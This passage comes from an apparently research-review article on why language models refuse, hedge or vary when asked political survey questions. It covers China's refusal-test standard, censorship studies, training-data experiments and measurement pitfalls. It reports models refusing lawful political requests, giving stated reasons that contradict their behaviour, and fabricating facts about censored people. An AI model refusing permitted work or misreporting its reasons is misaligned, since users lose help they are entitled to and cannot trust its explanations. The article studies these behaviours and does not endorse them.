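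A technical standard sets numerical requirements for meeting this general duty. A February 2024 version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included a bank of questions that models should refuse. The current version is the national standard GB/T 45654—2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, in force since 1 November 2025. It includes three tests of a model's output.

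| Questions in the test | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Questions covering all the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of those risks |

The questions to refuse must cover 17 risks, from subversion and separatism to obscenity and age discrimination. The questions to answer must cover China's political system, image, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects. A model that refuses every question about Chinese politics therefore cannot pass. It has to refuse some questions on a subject and answer others without including prohibited content.

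The pass marks encourage developers to aim above 95%, because a model that refuses exactly 95% of such questions in the long run would pass a 300-question test only a little over half the time. A model that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time.

The standard is formally a recommendation, and the refusal thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET's editors doubt the authorities can enforce its stricter parts. But it is meant to support the official registration of services, and DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, so developers have good reason to take it seriously.

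Developers can meet these requirements in several ways, which lead to different kinds of non-answers. Filtering the training data may leave a model without information about an event. Fine-tuning on safety examples can train it to refuse. Keyword lists and classifiers can block a question before the model replies. Providers must also threaten to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, and a suspension could interrupt a researcher's audit.

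Most items in Western questionnaires fall outside these restrictions. The standard requires models to answer every question that is neither obviously extreme nor an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content, which includes questions about a speed limit on German highways. This fits the German audit, where DeepSeek had no notable non-answers. DeepSeek's frequent refusals on abortion in Timoneda's conversations need another explanation.

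### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026), Pan and Xu asked large language models about subjects that the Chinese government is known to restrict. They drew 145 questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on Chinese social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Nearly all the questions have the form "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu." They ask for facts, so a rule against expressing political opinions cannot explain a refusal to answer them.

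Pan and Xu prompted nine models, four from China and five from the United States, some in 2023 and the others in 2025. They ran 100 conversations with each model, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, for which they could not complete all 100 at each setting. Each conversation contained all the questions in random order, so an early refusal could have influenced later answers.

The table shows the results for prompts in Chinese. Ranges cover different temperature settings.

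| Model | Refused | Average length in characters | Average length without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 172 | 337 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 265–279 | 386–425 | 21.5–22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7–32.0% | 180–184 | 244–251 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 422 | 447 | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 uncensored | 2.8% | 319 | 328 | Not scored |
| GPT-4 | 1.6–2.4% | 377–387 | 382–390 | 10.0–10.7% |
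| Llama 2 | 1.3% | 315 | 318 | Not scored |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 965–998 | 965–998 | 7.8–8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 513–518 | 513–518 | 6.2–7.1% |

All four Chinese models refused more often than any of the five American models. If origin made no difference, the chance of the Chinese models taking the top four places would be 1 in 126. However, the American models come from only two families, GPT and Llama. Counting each family once raises the chance to about 1 in 15, so the comparison is less conclusive than it might seem from the 14,500 answers per model.

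Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in replies limited to 100 characters. This method agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. One of the phrases is "I do not know", so the refusal rate includes admissions of ignorance, which could come from missing data rather than a restriction.

#### Shorter answers

Part of the difference in length comes from the refusals, which are short. Without them, the Chinese models' answers averaged about 360 characters and the American models' about 510. Most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, without which the American average falls to about 390. DeepSeek and ChatGLM also wrote longer answers than Llama 2.

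Comparing each model's answers across different sets of questions gives better evidence. Pan and Xu's supporting information gives average answer lengths for the 30 questions they considered less sensitive. DeepSeek's answers were about 31% shorter on the full set than on these 30, Ernie Bot's 23% and BaiChuan's 20%. The largest drop for an American model was 12%, and ChatGLM's answers hardly changed in length. Three of the Chinese models therefore wrote noticeably less on sensitive subjects even when they answered.

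#### Three kinds of inaccurate answer

Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist who was arrested. They found three patterns:

- *Refutation* disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as one.
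- *Avoidance* leaves out the central facts. A reply on internet censorship omitted the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully.
- *Fabrication* replaces the facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

A study that counts only refusals would miss all three. Fabrication is the hardest to interpret, because models also produce false claims about subjects that their training data barely covers. GPT-3.5, which was not subject to Chinese regulation, gave completely inaccurate answers 6% to 7% of the time.

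BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate is low partly because it refused many questions. The published figures appear to count refused questions in the denominator. If so, BaiChuan's 8.3% corresponds to about 21% of the questions it answered, compared with roughly 10% for ChatGLM and GPT-4. Differences of a few points are not reliable, since the scoring method agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time.

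#### Regulation or training data?

A Chinese developer may train its model on text that censors have already filtered, so the model could differ from an American one even if no law applied to it directly. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to separate the effect of censored training data from the effect of legal restrictions on models.

The researchers asked the same models the questions in English. If Chinese-language text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This counts against an explanation based only on the language of the prompt. It does not rule out training data as a cause, because what a model learns or fails to learn in one language can affect its answers in another.

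The 30 less sensitive questions cover subjects such as Deng Xiaoping, the charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these questions far less often than the full set. This difference rules out weak technology, general caution or different customer preferences as the main cause, since these should have affected the less sensitive questions too.

But this comparison does less to rule out gaps in the data as an explanation. Pan and Xu confirmed that a question was less sensitive by checking that information on it was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. A Chinese developer could therefore find text about the less sensitive subjects more easily. Either a legal restriction or a shortage of text would produce more refusals on the other 115 questions.

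Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the *Interim Measures* took effect. It refused 10% of the questions, while the later Chinese models refused 32% or more. This difference is consistent with the new rules having an effect, but it rests on a single earlier model, and Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness. China's wider censorship rules were also already in force when that version was released.

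Pan and Xu make no causal claim, because they observed finished models and could not vary the law while holding the data, the developer and the training constant. Their conclusion that regulation may be an important factor is reasonable, and government reports of enforcement support it. In a 2025 campaign, for instance, regulators reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The technical standard cannot explain most of the results, because Pan and Xu tested three of the four Chinese models in 2023, before even the February 2024 version appeared.

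### Safety refusal or censorship?

Developers everywhere train models to decline harmful requests, such as help with building a bomb. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) define censorship as a type of refusal that suppresses politically sensitive content, often because of outside rules or pressure. This definition depends on why the model refuses, which researchers can't observe directly because they see only the reply.

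The wording of a refusal does little to show whether it stems from a political restriction or an ordinary safety rule. ChatGLM sometimes declined Pan and Xu's factual questions on the grounds that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". The Chinese standard also puts separatism and terrorism on the same list of safety risks, so a developer who trains a model to refuse everything on that list may give it one standard apology for both.

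Changing the country in a request can help tell the two apart. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty, but complied with a similar request about challenging the European Union's authority to strengthen France's claim. The difference suggests political censorship, although the requests are not equivalent. France is already a sovereign state in every forum, and a dispute over Taiwan carries a risk of war that a dispute with the European Union does not.

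*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used much closer matches. Its 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused the version about China substantially more often, and treated the foreign and fictional versions alike. A general safety rule against helping with protests would have affected all three versions.

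The models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which was harsher on collective action than on criticism. The match is imperfect because the models also refused some requests that involved only criticism.

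The experiment shows that China-related politics affects these models' refusals, but it cannot show that the law is the cause. Censored training text or a cautious company policy could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues also found no statistically significant evidence that Chinese models singled out political requests more than American models did. The estimated gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but 24% of all possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups produced an effect at least as large.

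There is some evidence that at least part of the restriction in DeepSeek's R1 model comes from training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found similar behaviour in models distilled from R1, meaning models trained on its outputs. A filter on DeepSeek's servers could not directly affect a separate model that someone else runs. Because the trained part of the restriction is in the model itself, it can reach users in countries where the Chinese law does not apply.

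### Chatbots and questions about Russia

Companies may also restrict answers about a government that has no direct authority over how they train their models. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked earlier versions of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) political questions about Russia in more than one language. They compared the answers to see whether the chatbots' safeguards suppressed information that the Russian government considers harmful, particularly about Vladimir Putin.

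Comparing refusal rates across languages is useful because a rule that applied equally in all of them should not produce a gap. But if a model refused more often in Russian, that would not show that the Russian government required the refusals, even though they would suit it. The company might be more careful with users it assumed to be in Russia, or its safeguards might work differently in Russian.

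In a January 2026 study, Policy Genome asked six chatbots, including the Russian company Yandex's assistant Alice, seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, according to Euronews (2026). The study's author reports in the Kyiv Independent that Alice refused 86% of the questions in English and endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers, or six out of seven in each case. A researcher who compared only refusal rates would conclude that Alice was more open in Russian.

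### Flyers against foreign leaders

The broadest test of Western models is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body, funded through a trust set up by Meta, that reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. In March 2026 it sent seven types of request to ten models from six companies, including Meta. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places:

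- Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against criticising those in power
- Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them

The Board repeated each prompt five times and obtained 13,524 replies. It used programming interfaces with the optional content filters switched off, and sent every request in English from Australia. It defined refusal broadly, including flyers that failed to criticise their target and balanced replies to yes-or-no questions.

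| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion on a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| Text satirising or justifying violence | 94% | 92% |

The middle row matters most for questionnaire research. Local speech laws made no measurable difference to whether models gave an opinion. They were associated only with refusals to write critical material, and even on those requests the models differed greatly.

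| Model | Flyers and poems refused, permissive places | Flyers and poems refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These rates come from the Board's text. One of its tables contradicts them by showing refusals from Gemini 3 Flash on Taiwan.

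#### Compliance, caution or something learned?

In *An Export We Don't Want*, Oversight Board member Nicolas Suzor sees a "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect the restrictions of repressive states. In its own report, the Board says it cannot determine the cause.

The Western models probably did not refuse requests in order to comply directly with foreign law. The requests came from Australia, where criticizing foreign governments is legal. Google's two models would have faced the same legal duties, yet Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president by name, although Turkey prosecutes such criticism. Taiwan does not prosecute it, yet requests about Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. A government could still have pressured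 a company privately, which a study of outputs cannot detect.

Caution about the user's safety fits more of the results. Most models refused to write flyers, which someone might hand out at a protest, more often than poems. Some models also advised against protesting. The accompanying reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of 232 replies stating that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, compared with 12% of 145 such replies about permissive places.

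A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most flyers against Turkey's president, once explaining that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". It then wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, so it cannot have been following such a rule.

The models may have learned this caution from their training. Text about Thailand or Saudi Arabia often reports that critics went to prison, and post-training teaches models to avoid helping people do things that could endanger them. Together these could lead a model to refuse a request for a flyer about the Thai king even if no one at the company had considered Thai law. This would also explain the refusals on Taiwan, which much of the available text associates with a dangerous conflict. The Board thinks training data, post-training and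 companies' concerns about liability probably all contribute.

Compliance is a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek's behaviour on China, because the *Interim Measures* apply to its public service there. But in the opinion part of the study, DeepSeek V3.2 answered all 60 questions about Chinese leaders and institutions, always favourably.

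## Explanation three: disagreement and gaps in the training data

A model's answers may vary because the text it learned from contains conflicting views. The argument has three premises:

1. The training text contains opposing positions on an issue.
2. The model learns how often each position occurs.
3. Sampling reproduces that split over many runs.

If all three hold, a model's answers should vary most on the items that divide the people who write about them.

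### From divided text to varying answers

The second premise follows from how pre-training works. Suppose that a share *f* of the relevant passages continue with "agree" and the rest with "disagree", and that the model gives "agree" a probability of *p*. Training lowers the average penalty

*L*(*p*) = −*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* = *f*. If 60% of the passages agree, the best prediction is therefore 60%. At temperature 1, two runs would then match only 52% of the time.

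In practice, the model learns this share separately for each kind of context. It continues a campaign leaflet against speed limits differently from a report on road deaths, and a questionnaire item on its own resembles neither. The model's split between answers to the item may therefore differ from the split in the wider debate. The third premise also fails at temperature 0, the setting used in the German audit. At that setting, divided training text could have caused variation only if two answers were almost equally probable.

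*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers some support for the second premise. After training on a balanced corpus, most of its models had agreement scores close to 0.5, meaning no strong preference for either of the two groups compared. But a model could also average 0.5 by consistently agreeing with one group on half the questions and with the other group on the rest, in which case its answers would be perfectly stable.

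Disagreement in the training data is a poor explanation for refusals. People who disagree about speed limits argue for or against them, and few write that they cannot discuss the subject. A model that imitated these people would change sides between runs rather than decline to answer. Answers that take no position are easier to explain this way, because encyclopaedias and news reports often set out both sides of a debate.

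### How post-training can remove the split

Much post-training uses ratings of replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If *r* is the rating of a reply and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r* / β)

A moderate preference among raters can therefore make a model that gave mixed answers give the same one nearly every time. The table starts from an invented split on the speed-limit item.

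| Stage | Agree | Disagree | Balanced overview | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 58% | 39% | 3% | 49% |
| Raters prefer "agree" (*r*/β higher by 4) | 99% | 1% | 0% | 97% |
| Raters prefer the overview (*r*/β higher by 7) | 2% | 1% | 97% | 94% |

In the last row, the model almost always gives a no-position answer, although the training text was divided between two clear positions. A researcher who saw only the finished model could not recover the 58/39 split.

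*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that training can easily produce such a model. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten replies, five of them with an added instruction to be neutral. A judge labelled whether each reply endorsed the user's action, and the training rewarded neutral replies over all others. The trained model gave neutral replies 96% of the time in one evaluation and 45% in another. The prompts were not political questionnaires, but the method does not depend on the topic.

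### Divided, one-sided and missing text

"The training data" can cause trouble in different ways, and each should leave its own pattern before post-training changes it.

| Text about the item | Identical prompt, normal temperature | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | Answers switch between sides | Cues that suggest one side shift the split |
| One-sided | Answers are stable | The position survives paraphrase and reverses under negation |
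| Missing | Stable or variable, depending on the model's habits | Answers follow the option order or a habit of agreeing |

Gaps in the training data are the hardest cause to recognise. A model with little information about an item may always pick the first option, which can be mistaken for a firm opinion unless researchers reorder the options. In open-ended replies, it may also invent facts or say that it does not know.

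Unstable answers don't prove that an issue is polarised. In the German audit, ChatGPT's answers varied on federal powers over education, where the problem is probably a shortage of text more than bitter disagreement. Bottled drinking water was among the most variable items in Hanna and Hanna's Political Compass runs, although their ranking combines differences between models with changes between runs.

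### Political text behind three open models

Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so the first premise is usually impossible to check. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines models whose training text is public. A 2026 revision covers OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which have largely separate training data. For OLMo 3, the researchers also had the post-training data and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

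Researchers sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six collections of training data. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents were left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios ranging from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1.

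In a test on news articles, the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The neutral class is a greater limitation for research on non-answers because it includes both texts unrelated to politics and texts that present a political debate fairly. The latter are the most likely to teach a model to give no-position answers.

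A second classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled each document's stance on eight policy issues. The stance score for an issue is

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents in support and *O* the number opposed. A score near 0 means that the two sides are about equally common, which is what the first premise requires. The published counts for two of the pre-training collections give these splits:

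| Policy | Documents in favour, RefinedWeb | Documents in favour, The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 79% | 77% |
| Liberal society | 76% | 75% |
| Larger welfare state | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 61% | 59% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 46% | 46% |
| Law and order | 43% | 42% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 29% | 27% |
| Liberal economic policy | 26% | 27% |

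To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues reused the 239 statements from the 2024 study Ceron led. They combined six wordings of each statement with 12 instructions and ran every combination 30 times at temperature 1, giving 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training text, at 0.88 on average. The direction was the same at every OLMo 3 checkpoint, including the one before post-training, and only the strength changed.

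The paper identifies law and order as having the weakest signal of any issue, both in the text and in most of the models. This is consistent with models learning the split in their data. Two people who labelled 200 documents agreed reasonably well on this issue (kappa of 0.66), but the classifier was less precise on it than on any other, so its errors may have weakened the signal in the text.

#### What the correlation leaves open

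A model can score near 0 on law and order because its answer to each statement changes between runs, because its answers depend on the wording, or because it firmly supports some law-and-order measures and firmly opposes others. The average does not distinguish these cases, so the result is limited evidence about instability.

Training text can also look divided only because different items are grouped together. Suppose nearly all documents about policing argue for more of it and nearly all documents about surveillance argue for less. The issue as a whole would look divided, but the text on each item would be one-sided, so a model trained on it should answer consistently. Testing the argument requires counts for individual statements rather than broad policy areas.

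The correlation of 0.88 measures whether the text and the model lean the same way, not whether divided text leads to variable answers. Each model's correlation is based on only eight points, and the 95% interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues state that the relationship is an association and that changing the data might not change the model proportionally.

Finally, the model scores include only statements that the model answered, so a high correlation cannot explain why other answers are missing. Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant. Pythia has had no post-training, so its invalid answers probably reflect an inability to follow the instructions rather than a refusal to discuss politics.

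### How one model's neutral replies teach another

To see when non-answers arise, researchers have to follow a model through post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, across 11 topics and generated five replies to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply was supportive, neutral or opposed. Two authors checked 100 cases and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

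Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, teaches a model to imitate sample replies. Bhatia and colleagues compared two public collections of such replies. In WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, which consists of synthetic instructions and replies, 67% were supportive.

The models' replies soon resembled the training examples. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's replies by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

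Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat has this effect because its replies come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If so, a developer could produce a model that avoids political positions just by training it on another company's chatbot conversations, which reflect that company's policy. The explanations based on developers' rules and on training data therefore overlap, and a refusal does not show that the model's own developer wanted it.

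The next stage, training on preferred and rejected replies, usually changed less. In the two standard data sets, both replies to a prompt tended to take a similar stance and differed mainly in style. The paper calls the resulting drift minimal, but it also reports that one method lowered the neutral share on climate change by 24 points and raised the supportive share by 27.

The researchers built a data set in which the preferred and rejected replies took opposite sides, and its effect depended on the training method. PPO hardly changed the model's stance on immigration. DPO greatly strengthened the model's support for immigration when the preferred replies were supportive, but only partly reversed its stance when they were opposed.

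These results show that examples can make neutral replies much more common. They don't measure whether a model replies the same way each time it is asked the same question, because the published shares are averages over many questions. A neutral share of 60% could come from a model that is neutral in 60% of its replies to each question, or from one that is always neutral on 60% of the questions. The neutral label also appears to combine refusals, replies that take no position and replies that endorse a middle position.

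### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that pre-training text can change political answers. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for passages that match news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this language had spread elsewhere on the web.

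They then changed the training text themselves, which Pan and Xu could not do when they compared Chinese and English prompts. They continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates
- a random sample of general web text without the documents that matched state media

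Each version then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers put 144 questions about China to each version and compared its answers with those of the model without the extra documents. If the extra documents had no effect, a version's answer should be more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less.

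The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the difference after training on 64,000 documents. The original model and the one trained on general web text said yes. The model trained on unscripted state news said no and described a hybrid system, and the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

Because the versions differed only in the added documents, this experiment is causal evidence that training data can change a model's answers. It may overstate the effect on a model already trained on a lot of Chinese text, although Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1. They also say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

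#### Why a shift in stance does not explain instability

Suppose a model calls China an autocracy in 90% of runs. Two runs then give the same answer 82% of the time. If new training text lowers the share to 50%, two runs match only half the time, but if it lowers the share to 10%, they again match 82% of the time. The same kind of text can therefore make a model less consistent or leave it as consistent as before, depending on how often the model gave each answer beforehand and how much text the developer adds.

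A large amount of repetitive, one-sided text should eventually make answers more consistent. The 80% reported by Waight and colleagues is the share of questions on which one model's answer was more favourable than the other's. They did not measure variation between runs, and this share can rise even if each model gives the same answer on every run.

The study is more informative about wording consistency across languages. In a separate test, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that were not about China. If the training text in each language favours a different side, a model can answer consistently within each language and still give contradictory answers across the two.

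### Do divisive questions get more variable answers?

If polarised training data makes a model's answers inconsistent, the questions with the most divided human answers should also have the most variable model answers. Researchers could test this directly, but there is little evidence on it.

Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (they are a different group from the Moore and colleagues who studied consistency across paraphrases). They selected 38 Pew Research Center survey questions that had no correct answer and at least 5,000 human responses each. They measured human disagreement as the entropy of the responses and compared it with eight measures of uncertainty in small Llama and Mistral models. Because they read the token probabilities after a single prompt, they did not need repeated runs.

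Only three of the eight measures reached a correlation of 0.3 in either direction for most of the models. This is a low threshold, because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation and, with 38 questions, falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Two of the three successful measures are calculated for each answer option. They seem to show whether a model favours popular answers, rather than whether it is uncertain about divisive questions. The third is the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, some of which are not answers. It matched human disagreement better in smaller models than in larger ones, so the match may be weaker in current systems.

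The entropy of the permitted answers alone is the measure closest to repeat stability. The paper contradicts itself about whether this measure passed for most models, first omitting it from the measures that did and then stating that it did.

The number of answer options may also have inflated the correlations. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit with two options and 2 bits with four, so questions with more options tend to have higher entropy for both people and models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids this by dividing the entropy by its maximum for each question. Moore and colleagues do not describe a similar correction for either the human or the model answers.

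Two studies of text labelling provide conflicting evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that human coders disagreed more about texts on which language models also disagreed. The coders' average entropy was 0.537 for the texts that the models disputed least and 0.800 for those they disputed most, roughly equivalent to an 88/12 split and a 76/24 split. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), human disagreement about whether comments were toxic was only weakly related to how often a model's label changed when the prompt changed. The strongest correlations were negative, so the labels changed more on the comments that people agreed about. Both studies provide only indirect evidence, because deciding what a text means is a different task from taking a position on a policy.

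Differences between models are another problem for the argument. In their European Social Survey study, Wightman and colleagues asked every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77% of the questions it answered, GPT-5.5 on 54% and DeepSeek V4 on 15%. These models may have been trained on different text, but the stances in the four pre-training collections that Ceron and colleagues compared were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. If the same is true of commercial training data, most of the gap between 15% and 77% must come from something else, such as post-training, default temperatures or a tendency to choose the middle of the scale.

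### Questions that people also leave unanswered

Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions from their main analysis because at least one of the ten models declined them in all 20 runs. Four of the eight were also among the questions that people most often left unanswered.

The overlap is probably more than a coincidence. If the comparison was with the eight questions that people skipped most, chance alone would produce an overlap of at least four only 1% to 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the questions as unrelated, and several belong to the same group, such as the items on gender equality. A question could also make the list because of just one model.

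People do not necessarily disagree about the questions they skip, so the overlap is not evidence for the polarised-data argument. Most of the excluded questions dealt with controversial topics or specific institutions. People may skip a question on trust in the European Parliament because they know little about it, while a model may decline because post-training taught it to say it has no feelings of trust.

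Missing text is not a convincing explanation either, at least for the question people skipped most, which asks where they place themselves between left and right. Much has been written about left and right in politics, but a model that has learned to say it has no personal opinions would decline to place itself however much of that text it was trained on.

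## Explanation four: failures in producing or reading the answer

An answer can also change or go missing for reasons unrelated to politics, because each step in producing and recording it can fail in its own way. The model has to read the item, pick an option and write a reply, the provider has to deliver the reply, and the researcher's software has to record it.

| Step | What can fail | Sign | Check |
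|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the item | The model overlooks a "not" | It agrees with a statement and its negation | Reverse the meaning without using "not" |
| Reading the item | The item asks two things at once | Free-text replies treat the two parts separately | Split the item |
| Reading the item | A translation changes the question | Only one language gives a different answer | Ask a native speaker to compare the versions |
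| Choosing an option | The model favours a letter or position | Its choice moves when the options move | Rotate letters and positions, then average |
| Choosing an option | The model favours "agree" or "yes" | It agrees with opposite statements | Use equal numbers of statements in each direction |
| Choosing an option | No option fits | It invents an option or adds conditions | Offer "none of these" on a sample of items |
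| Writing the reply | A token limit cuts the reply off | The token count equals the limit | Raise the limit and run the item again |
| Delivering the reply | A filter blocks the text | The text is empty and a status field gives a safety code | Store the code and count these cases separately |
| Delivering the reply | Another model answers | The model name changes between replies | Record the name and switch off automatic replacement |
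| Recording the answer | The parser or judge misreads the text | The recorded option contradicts the reply | Read a sample of replies for every label |

### Items that don't ask what the researcher meant

The statement "Highways should have a general speed limit and a toll" combines two proposals. If a model would agree with the speed limit but not the toll, no answer option fits, and its answer may vary between runs depending on which proposal influences it more.

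A question can also lack the option a model would have chosen. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The scenarios on arms control offered a choice between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 replies on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation under certain conditions. Without that option, the models had to give an answer that looked unconditional.

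Translation introduces errors that are easy to miss. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 political issues and machine-translated many of the prompts. They consider translation errors unlikely, but one of their published examples contains a serious one. The English prompt asks which side is justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian version keeps this meaning, but the Russian version asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict and misspells Russia in the list of answers. The error had no visible effect, since none of the seven models that received translated prompts changed its stance on this issue. On a less familiar dispute, such an error could easily be mistaken for a difference in a model's political stance between languages.

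Answers to reversed questions also need careful interpretation. Alali and colleagues count a change of stance when a model's answers to a question and its reversed version support different sides. This happened in 27 of 216 combinations of model and issue. But one of their pairs asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, so a model could answer yes to both without contradicting itself.

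### Preferences for a letter or a position

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on matters such as sex and health insurance. They varied the order of the answers and measured how much more often a model picked the letter A than chance would predict:

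A-bias = share of "A" answers − 1/*k*

where *k* is the number of options. All the models showed a substantial bias. When the researchers averaged over the different orders, the models without post-training divided their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. Most of what had looked like differences between these models came from the letters and their order.

An even split is a reasonable result for questions about the sex or health insurance of a respondent who does not exist, so it doesn't show that models lack political positions. Models with post-training also split less evenly. The study is better evidence about the method, because a researcher who used only one order would have reported answers that the order produced.

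Current models differ widely in how much the order of the options affects their answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the leading models' answers on a law school admission test, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. Each of these questions has a correct answer, which a capable model can find in any position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed this help by showing models only the answer options from legal questions. GPT-5.6 still chose the four positions about equally often, but a Claude Sonnet model did not.

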